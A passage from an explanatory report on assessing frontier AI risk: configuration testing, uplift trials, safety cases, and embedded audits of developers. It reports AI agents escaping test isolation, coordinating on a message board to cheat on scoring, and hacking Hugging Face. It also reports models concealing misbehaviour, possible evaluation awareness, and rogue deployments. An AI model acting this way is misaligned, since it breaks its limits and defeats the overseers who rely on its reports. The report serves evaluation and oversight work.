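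One setting can also change the effect of another. An evaluator who starts from one configuration and changes one setting at a time needs only eight tests (the starting point plus 3 + 1 + 1 + 2 changes). Suppose the model succeeds 20% of the time at the starting point, 30% with maximum effort alone, and 35% with the custom harness alone. Adding the two gains to the starting rate predicts 45%. But if the extra effort helps mainly when the harness keeps track of long work, the two together might reach 70%, which the evaluator would miss without testing the combination.

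Behaviour is harder to bound than capability, because no setting reliably produces the worst behaviour. OpenAI suspects that Sol overstepped its instructions more often than GPT-5.5 partly because Sol is more persistent at the highest levels of effort. Safety tests at the lowest effort could easily miss this persistence. Those tests are still useful for assessing everyday chats, but the coding agent needs its own test at high effort.

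A few random checks help, though less than one might hope. Suppose that 6 of the 44 untested configurations are more dangerous than the supposed ceiling. The chance that four random checks include at least one of them is:

1 − (38/44 × 37/43 × 36/42 × 35/41) ≈ 0.46

The evaluator would miss all six more than half the time. Extra tests are usually more useful on combinations there is some reason to worry about, such as a new product with more tools.

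Developers also add configurations after the tests. An assessment of Sol as a single agent would not automatically cover ultra mode. OpenAI makes a similar inference when it treats safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro. That inference may well be right, but a short test of the Pro version on the riskiest tasks would be more convincing than arguing that the two are similar.

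### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model cannot control how others configure it. Once the weights are public, anyone running the model can choose the system prompt, precision, tools and filters, and can fine-tune away its refusals. Companies that sell access also make different choices. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that two hosts offering the same number of models may support different variants and context windows.

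Which tests matter depends on whether the model's weights are open. For a closed model, a strong filter is good reason to think most users cannot get dangerous help. For an open-weight model, the evaluator has to assume that a determined attacker will use it without safeguards. OpenAI made this assumption when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for its own danger tests. The larger version, gpt-oss-120B, refused 47.1% of the dangerous and dual-use prompts in BioTIER, the best result for any open-weight model. A casual user may see refusals at about that rate, but the rate doesn't show how much dangerous help an attacker could get.

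Evaluators should also avoid measuring an open-weight model's capabilities through whichever host is cheapest. A badly configured host can make the model look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is, while an attacker can run the same weights properly. The developer's recommended setup is a better starting point. The report should name the host and the precision, which OpenAI's playbook does not include in its list of what to disclose about a tested system. These details matter much more for models that anyone can serve than for those OpenAI serves itself.

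Moonshot now gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before users do. This should reduce accidental differences, but it cannot stop someone from deliberately removing the safeguards.

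## What turns test results into a defensible risk judgement?

A test result describes what a model did. That is not enough to judge risk, even if the result holds for the released version in its usual configuration. An assessor also has to work out who might use the model to cause harm, how much it would help them, what obstacles they would still face and how bad the outcome could be. Tests of the model provide only part of that evidence.

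### From a score to a risk

Assessors usually start from a threat model, because the same score can matter much more under one threat model than another. For example, a language model that is excellent at troubleshooting virology experiments is a serious concern if the actor has a laboratory but their experiments keep failing. It makes little difference if the actor can't get the materials.

The table lists the steps from a score to a risk judgement.

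| Step | Question | Useful evidence | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | How did the model do on the test? | Results, number of runs, settings | Evaluator |
| Capability | Can the model do the kind of task the test stands for? | Transcripts, refusal counts, runs with a better harness and a larger budget | Evaluator and developer |
| Uplift | How much better do people do with the model than with the tools they already had? | Controlled trials with people | Developers and a few research groups |
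| Remaining obstacles | What else does the actor need? | Knowledge of materials, equipment, hands-on skills and policing | Subject experts and governments |
| Safeguards | How often would the developer stop the actor? | Attacks on the safeguards, monitoring logs, records of banned accounts | Developer, and red-teamers in part |
| Likelihood and severity | How many people would try, and what would a success do? | Intelligence, records of past attacks, models of epidemics | Governments and academic researchers |
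| Threshold | Is this more risk than the developer said it would accept? | A precise threshold, written before the test | Developer, sometimes a regulator |

Uplift depends on what users could have done without the model, so a very capable model provides little if a search engine and a textbook would have done nearly as well, and a mediocre one can provide a lot if its users had nothing better. Uplift also depends on the user's expertise, since a hint that saves an expert a month may be useless to a beginner.

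A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the later steps matter. Suppose N groups a year attempt some kind of attack, and each would succeed with probability p without the model. The model multiplies that probability by u, but the safeguards keep a share s of the groups from getting any help. The number of extra successful attacks per year is then:

N × p × (u − 1) × (1 − s)

If 10 groups each have a 1% chance of success, the model doubles that chance and safeguards stop 80% of the groups, the formula gives 10 × 0.01 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.02 extra attacks a year, or one every 50 years. If the model instead multiplies the chance by five and safeguards stop only half the groups, the result is 0.2 a year, or one every five years. The model could have the same benchmark score in both cases. The formula also leaves out people who would try only because the model exists, and nobody knows the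 number of groups or their chance of success with any precision.

Outside evaluators usually have good evidence only for the first two steps, and developers often keep evidence about the later ones to themselves. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Dario Amodei's reply to a critic, in which he said that Anthropic has strong biological safeguards partly because it had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials". He also said the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. Both facts are highly relevant to risk, but the reply gives no numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how large the uplift was or who received it.

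The threshold can also weaken a risk judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. A company may have good reasons to rewrite a threshold that proved vague or badly placed, but "below the threshold" can then mean different things in consecutive reports. A judgement should therefore quote the exact wording of the threshold it used.

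### Expert-level answers and novices in a laboratory

The public evidence is best on the step from capability to uplift, at least in biology, where the results seem at first to conflict.

In April 2026, SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with human experts on four sets of written questions. The model scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, 56.2% on molecular biology methods, 64.7% on work with especially dangerous pathogens and 53.2% on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. It outscored every expert on the first three sets and all but one on the fourth, where that person had answered only two questions. It also beat the median expert on three computer-based tasks that combined biology with software, though it sometimes made simple mistakes such as wrong indentation in a Python script.

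The three biologists who questioned GPT-5.5 at length were also impressed. In one conversation, they gave the model a set of samples and a research aim, and it proposed experiments much like those in a then unpublished follow-up study. But in another, it misread a paper and kept defending its reading until the biologist pointed out the error.

The best public evidence on uplift comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory methods. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Everyone then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

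The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a modified virus of a kind used in gene therapy, and measure RNA. The researchers told them only the goals. They had to find a method themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

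The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 (5.2%) did, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

| | SecureBio's tests | The trial by Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.5, before its release in April 2026 | Models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI available from June to August 2025 |
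| Who did the work | The model | Novices, with or without a model |
| Comparison | Experts answering the same questions | Novices with the internet but no AI |
| Tasks | Written questions and work on a computer | Physical laboratory work over eight weeks |
| Safeguards | Outside filter off, trained refusals on | Safety classifiers off |
| Main result | Above nearly every expert | No significant difference |

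Neither result refutes the other, because they concern different models, users and outcomes. SecureBio found extensive knowledge in GPT-5.5 but did not measure whether a beginner could use it. Hong and colleagues measured what beginners achieved with models released well before GPT-5.5, so their result cannot show how much GPT-5.5 would help a beginner, let alone a trained virologist.

Newer models probably don't explain the whole gap, though. Trial participants who could consult OpenAI's o3 still rarely finished the work, even though o3 had scored twice the virologists' average on SecureBio's virology test.

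Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. A biologist caught GPT-5.5 misreading a paper, but a beginner might have spent a week acting on the error. Participants may also have used the models badly. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have been enough. For the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which is plausible for skills that are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

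The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline result suggests. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by about three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

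The results also suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but it was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated the typical uplift at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

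The design left out some obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as buying materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified the DNA task. It also left out help that an attacker might have, such as more training in using AI, specialised biology software or more than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The developers' Frontier Model Forum helped fund the study and had a seat on the advisory board, but it had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main measure before they began.

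SecureBio's judgement about GPT-5.5 fits both sets of findings. The model tended to discuss dangerous subjects in general terms and withhold practical details. SecureBio thought this would probably limit the uplift for novices, but that an experienced biologist might still benefit from its advice on which research direction to take and where the difficulties lie. Testing whether experts benefit would require a trial with experts, who are scarce and expensive and, even without AI, succeed much more often than novices.

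### How much reassurance a passed test provides

How much a passed test should lower an estimate of the danger depends on how likely the danger seemed beforehand and how often the test is wrong. Bayes' theorem gives the exact relationship, which is easiest to follow by imagining a large number of models.

Suppose that, before testing, an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. The test misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 30 of those pass. The other 900 are safe and 810 of them pass. The chance that a model which passed is dangerous is therefore:

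30 / (30 + 810) ≈ 3.6%

The test has cut the probability by almost two thirds, which is useful but may not be enough if the danger is catastrophic. Of the 160 models the test flags, 70 are dangerous and 90 are safe, so a flagged model is still more likely to be safe than dangerous. It needs further investigation before anyone declares it dangerous.

The next table varies the starting estimate and the miss rate, and keeps the rate of false alarms at 10%.

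| Chance of danger before the test | After a pass, if the test misses 10% | If it misses 30% | If it misses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 4.5% | 12.5% | 19.2% |

With the 10% starting estimate, the remaining risk is almost five times as high when the test misses half of all dangerous models as when it misses a tenth. Assessors seldom know which of these columns applies, because hardly anyone measures the miss rate. Measuring it requires a collection of models already known to be dangerous. Developers can build some by deliberately training models to misbehave, then check whether the usual tests catch them. But an evaluator would have to catch 29 out of 29 to be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 10%, and models made dangerous on purpose may be easier to catch than those that became dangerous by accident.

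There are also specific reasons to suspect that tests for misalignment often miss it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and questioned how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested.

A second test helps only if its errors differ from the first test's. If the two tests have the same error rates and their errors are independent, passing both lowers the probability from 3.6% to 1.2%. If the second test passes and flags exactly the same models as the first, the probability stays at 3.6%. Two evaluators who use similar simulated offices to look for deception may be closer to the second case, even though they report their results separately.

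The same reasoning applies to the laboratory trial. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that AI doubles a novice's odds of finishing the central tasks and that it has no effect. With a 36% chance of detecting a doubling, the trial would find nothing significant 64% of the time even if the doubling were real, compared with about 95% of the time if there were no effect. The absence of a significant difference should therefore lower their estimate only from 50% to about 40%:

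0.5 × 0.64 / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.40

The AI group did slightly worse on this measure, which would lower the estimate a little more. But anyone who was seriously worried before the trial should still be fairly worried after it.

### How METR reached two reassuring conclusions

In practice, assessors usually combine uneven evidence informally rather than with a calculation like this, as two of METR's conclusions from 2026 illustrate.

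METR had no reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This evidence suggested that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and METR did not believe it would enable fully automated AI research.

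This was a reasonable argument in the summer of 2026, but it works only if the best existing models are well short of the threshold. An assessor who is sure of that doesn't need to know exactly how good the new model is. As models get closer to the threshold, knowing that a new model is about as good as the others becomes less reassuring. A trend also can't rule out a sudden jump, which is when an independent measurement would be most valuable. The scores also came from the company whose model was being assessed.

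METR was also somewhat reassured that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and that OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents, which the company then shared with METR. METR thought OpenAI would therefore probably also notice something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. But it said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

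The reasoning is consistent, because if visible misbehaviour is reassuring, its absence must be somewhat worrying. But the evidence is thin, since catching clumsy misbehaviour shows only that the monitors work on clumsy misbehaviour, and a model capable of systematic deception would presumably be less clumsy. METR's main reason for not expecting a catastrophe was instead that it thought current models were limited more by their capabilities than by their alignment, so it focused its testing on capabilities.

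METR's October 2026 judgement about Anthropic also relied on the models' limited capabilities. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the company's report, which argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that this was true, but they found the company's evidence far from adequate and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called their review relatively lightweight because they had worked only from the internal version of the report.

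The reviewers could accept the conclusion while rejecting the case for it because they had another reason to believe it. They thought the models were probably not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, even if Anthropic had failed to notice that they were misaligned. This reason gets weaker with every new model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had relied partly on the same reason when it agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. A year later, reviewers still relied heavily on limited capability, even though the models were far stronger.

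METR has been stricter when it thought a report lacked good evidence even about capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. The model did so well on most of the company's autonomy tests that they could no longer rule much out, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The sample was small and everyone in it worked for the company that wanted to release the model, although people who work with a model every day do know things that no benchmark measures. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public report, and published an updated review that took the planned changes into account.

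A model can also cross a warning threshold while the risk is still low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. A company that has evidence only that the risk is low should therefore not announce that its model is below the threshold, particularly if crossing the threshold obliges it to act.

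### Safety cases and their critics

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each one. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs write safety cases for regulators. The structure helps readers find the weakest step, which they can easily miss in a long system card.

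Anthropic's recent risk reports look much like safety cases, but the company treats the two as different. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) set out to describe how much risk the company's deployed models already posed, and concluded that it was very low but not fully negligible. Someone writing a safety case, by contrast, has to argue for a conclusion chosen in advance, which gives them a reason to look for supporting evidence and stop when they have enough. However, a company that has already released its models also has an interest in finding that the risk is low.

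In its August 2026 report, Anthropic divided its case about misalignment into eight claims:

- Capability: the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do serious harm unnoticed (claim 1).
- Alignment: the expected harm from known misalignment is low, unknown severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely, and the expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low (claims 2 to 4).
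- Mitigation: monitoring and other controls are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment, and somewhat likely to prevent one from unknown misalignment that appears everywhere (claims 5 and 6).
- Completeness: the threat modelling is sufficient, and the risk that someone deliberately made a model misaligned is low (claims 7 and 8).

A fairly clear weak point in the case is that it depends heavily on Anthropic's claim that hidden misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely. Anthropic thinks its controls are only "somewhat likely" to stop such a model. It supports the claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it trained models adversarially, an analysis of how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. It considers two of these lines of evidence enough only for "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify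 "very unlikely" if they fail for different reasons, but a model that is good at hiding its goals could undermine several of them at once. Anthropic lists among the limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than it believes.

The wording makes the case hard to check because a reader who accepts it can't tell how much risk they are accepting. If "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" means 60%, the chance of hidden misalignment that the controls fail to stop is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. If "very unlikely" means 10% instead, the chance is 4%. Limits on what the model can do would lower both figures.

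Cotra's main complaint in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) is that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. She therefore wants outside investigators to spend less time checking safety cases and more time producing evidence, by forming hypotheses about risk and finding creative ways to test them.

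Cotra also wants them to publish as much of that evidence as possible. Companies could then learn each other's methods in enough detail to copy them, independent scientists could join the debate, and everyone could judge how good the evaluators were. She points to METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which she worked on. METR published its methods but not its prompts or code, and she thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can.

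Her view is persuasive for the science. In METR's October 2026 assessment of AI research at Anthropic, for example, METR and Anthropic researchers were both significantly uncertain how to interpret what they had seen, and outside scientists could have helped if Anthropic had not redacted so much of it. Still, some evidence has to stay private. Companies also keep releasing models while the science catches up, and someone has to decide each time whether the existing evidence is good enough. A structured argument is useful for that decision, provided its authors give numbers where they can and admit which claims have little evidence behind them.

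### Writing up a result without overclaiming

Suppose an outside evaluator runs a six-week trial of an invented model, Model X. It gives 60 novices the model and a web browser, and another 60 only the browser. In the first group, 9 people complete a laboratory task. In the second, 6 do. A press release might put it like this:

> Independent testing confirms that Model X provides no meaningful help with biological weapons and is safe to release.

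Almost none of this follows from the trial. "No significant difference" has become "no help", one laboratory task has become weapons in general, and 60 novices have become everyone. The word "safe" also takes in safeguards, likelihood and severity, which the evaluator did not study. The trial supports something more like this:

> In a six-week trial, 9 of 60 novices completed one laboratory task with Model X, compared with 6 of 60 who had only a web browser. The difference is not statistically significant. The true success rate with Model X could plausibly be anywhere from 43% lower than with a browser alone to almost four times as high. The evaluator used the July 3 checkpoint at high reasoning effort, with outside filters off. The trial provides no evidence about trained biologists, the difficulty of getting materials, or later versions of the model.

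The second version is longer and much less quotable, but a developer can use it. If the developer's threshold is a doubling of novices' success at this task, the trial can't show which side of it Model X is on. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 10% to 20%, the evaluator would need about this many people in each group:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.10² ≈ 196

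That is nearly 400 novices in total, more than three times as many as took part. A developer that doesn't want to wait for a trial of that size could assume Model X is above the threshold and release it with the safeguards such a model would require.

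## Which risks can tests of a finished model not reach?

Outsiders usually test a model shortly before its release, by which time the developer's staff may have been using it, or earlier versions, for some time. The developer may also run models it never intends to release. The danger from this internal use depends partly on things that no test of the model can measure, such as whether the company's monitors cover all its AI agents, how well it isolates its test systems, and how managers respond when someone notices a problem.

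### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability on its own systems, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

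OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had no plans to release the model, so outside evaluators would never have received it for a pre-release assessment.

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They report that roughly 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. Many were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident,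 and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

Copies of Sol also took part, and some of them put private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Outsiders had tested Sol before its release, and METR had reported that it cheated unusually often. Its tendency to cheat was therefore known, but testing one agent in its own sandbox cannot show what hundreds of agents will do once they can share discoveries.

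OpenAI also missed several chances to stop the agents. The agents left their first unauthorised message on May 12, during a training run, and an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the hacking tests. The agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers by July 11, but OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise the alarm until July 19. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists this delay of about a week among its main takeaways.

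These were failures of isolation, monitoring and communication between teams. Testing a launch candidate could have produced more evidence that the models cheat, but it could not have revealed that a warning had not reached the people who needed it.

Besides the three intrusions by Anthropic's models, a Meta model reportedly compromised another company's systems during hacking tests. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

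### What happens during training

Some problems appear during training and are hard to see in the finished model. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. An evaluator with only the final checkpoint would see the high rate but not when it rose, and knowing when it rose would help identify the cause.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by researchers at GovAI and other institutions, warns that a model might start scheming during training and then learn to make its stated reasoning look innocent. The final checkpoint could then look safer than earlier ones even though the model was still scheming.

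There is some evidence that tests of a single checkpoint can miss serious misbehaviour. Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called "Hacker-Opus", but the same checkpoint was very willing to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. A better checkpoint test can therefore catch such misbehaviour, but this one copied an attack that had already happened. Evaluators who can see what a model was rewarded for in training have a better chance of guessing what to test for before an attack happens.

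### METR's assessment of four companies

METR had already tried assessing companies over a period of time, rather than a single model before launch. It examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, and published the results in May as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning traces. The companies also answered a detailed questionnaire and provided non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving.

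METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into three parts, much as a detective might:

- Means: what harmful actions could the agents take?
- Motive: might they attempt such actions?
- Opportunity: would the company's safeguards let them succeed?

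Tests of a model can provide good evidence about means and some evidence about motive, but opportunity depends on the company.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make those deployments highly robust against attempts to detect and stop them. It did not claim that any such deployment had happened. It expected that agents would be able to make rogue deployments substantially more robust in the following months.

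Such findings can also go out of date quickly. Agents at OpenAI left their first unauthorised message eight weeks after METR's assessment period ended and a week before the report came out. METR tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

The four companies had no right to approve the report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements. But each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and could redact or anonymise that information. METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Readers therefore learn about the risk across the four companies but little about which one manages it worst.

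### Embedded assessments

METR's report relied largely on information the companies supplied. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. They can check how a safeguard works in practice and ask the people who run it about anything that looks odd. Regulators in other industries already do this. The US nuclear regulator, for example, keeps at least two resident inspectors at every plant.

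The first embedded assessment of a frontier developer took place at Anthropic. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR published the work in March 2026.

The second was the Hugging Face investigation, for which Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but they could not query the main model or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, because there was so much material. They also did not examine the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. Their report is good evidence about why the agents behaved as they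 did, but readers still depend on OpenAI for most of the account of the company's own failures.

In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving an outside team desks, company laptops and ongoing access comparable to what its internal risk assessors have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get this access, and compared them to resident bank examiners.

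OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements in more detail. The table compares these arrangements with the earlier ones.

| Assessment | Scope | Duration | What the developer can redact | Publication |
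|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | 3 weeks, one person | Sensitive information | METR published its findings |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident | 6 days, three people | Anything non-public except the general scope and terms | Full report |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Risks inside the company | Ongoing, six people | Narrow categories of sensitive information | METR reports, and Anthropic has no veto |
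| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | 4 months, six people | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Two reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers that one run | Confidential information | METR publishes independently |
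| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | 6 weeks from early December | Intellectual property and other non-public information | One report, with no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internals to monitor and debug training | During the collaboration | Confidential information | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

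Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model, but its public report will include results only for released models. This restriction is particularly awkward because an internal-only model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is independent of the company's management. This may get problems fixed, but outsiders will have to trust the committee.

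Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Critics think the November agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that the scopes are very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on an approved list. Von Arx also points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff might discuss a problem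 long before it appears in a formal document.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

The assessors will see material that outsiders could not see before, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations and their planned work, but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, which is a fair description because the main readers of its assessment are OpenAI's own researchers.

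### What should the terms be?

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sets out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before they start.

| Question | Options | GovAI's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, security controls and permissions, alignment | All three, at a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | Combine them, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
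| How long does it last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | If it cannot be continuous, on a schedule and after important events |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree all of these in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
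| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually government if the company does not act |

If the developer decides when to invite evaluators, it may choose a time when it expects good results. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives the developer time to prepare. A surprise visit would show how it normally operates, but evaluators may need security checks and company laptops before they can look at anything. A team permanently based at the developer avoids most of these problems, provided it can choose what to investigate.

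The AI Evaluator Forum published a shorter list of minimum conditions on September 18, in an open letter that more than 100 people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It has five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent, control their own reports and disclose conflicts of interest.
2. Companies use several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree publicly.
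3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, subject only to limited redactions, and can speak directly to the board.
4. Companies cannot retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and funding continues regardless.
5. Evaluators have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

OpenAI's November programme meets part of the second condition because it uses four organisations with different specialities, but it does not meet the fifth. The ban on publishing Transluce's results for internal-only models also seems to conflict with the third condition, which allows only a time-limited process for redacting critical information.

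The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage directs, has proposed four assurance levels that describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems with restricted access, similar to the outside testing that developers already allow. Levels 2 and 3 each give the auditor deeper access and rely less on the company's word. Level 4 is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, and would be strong enough to support an international treaty.

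The word "embedded" only describes where evaluators work, so the scale is useful for judging how much they can verify. An evaluator could work in a developer's office for months and still be far from level 4 if the company chose every document they saw.

### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Evaluators with laptops and security passes may still produce nothing that supports a conclusion. The Hugging Face investigators had over a thousand transcripts and still had to reconstruct parts of what happened. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) accepts that embedding evaluators in a company "may not amount to much" if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

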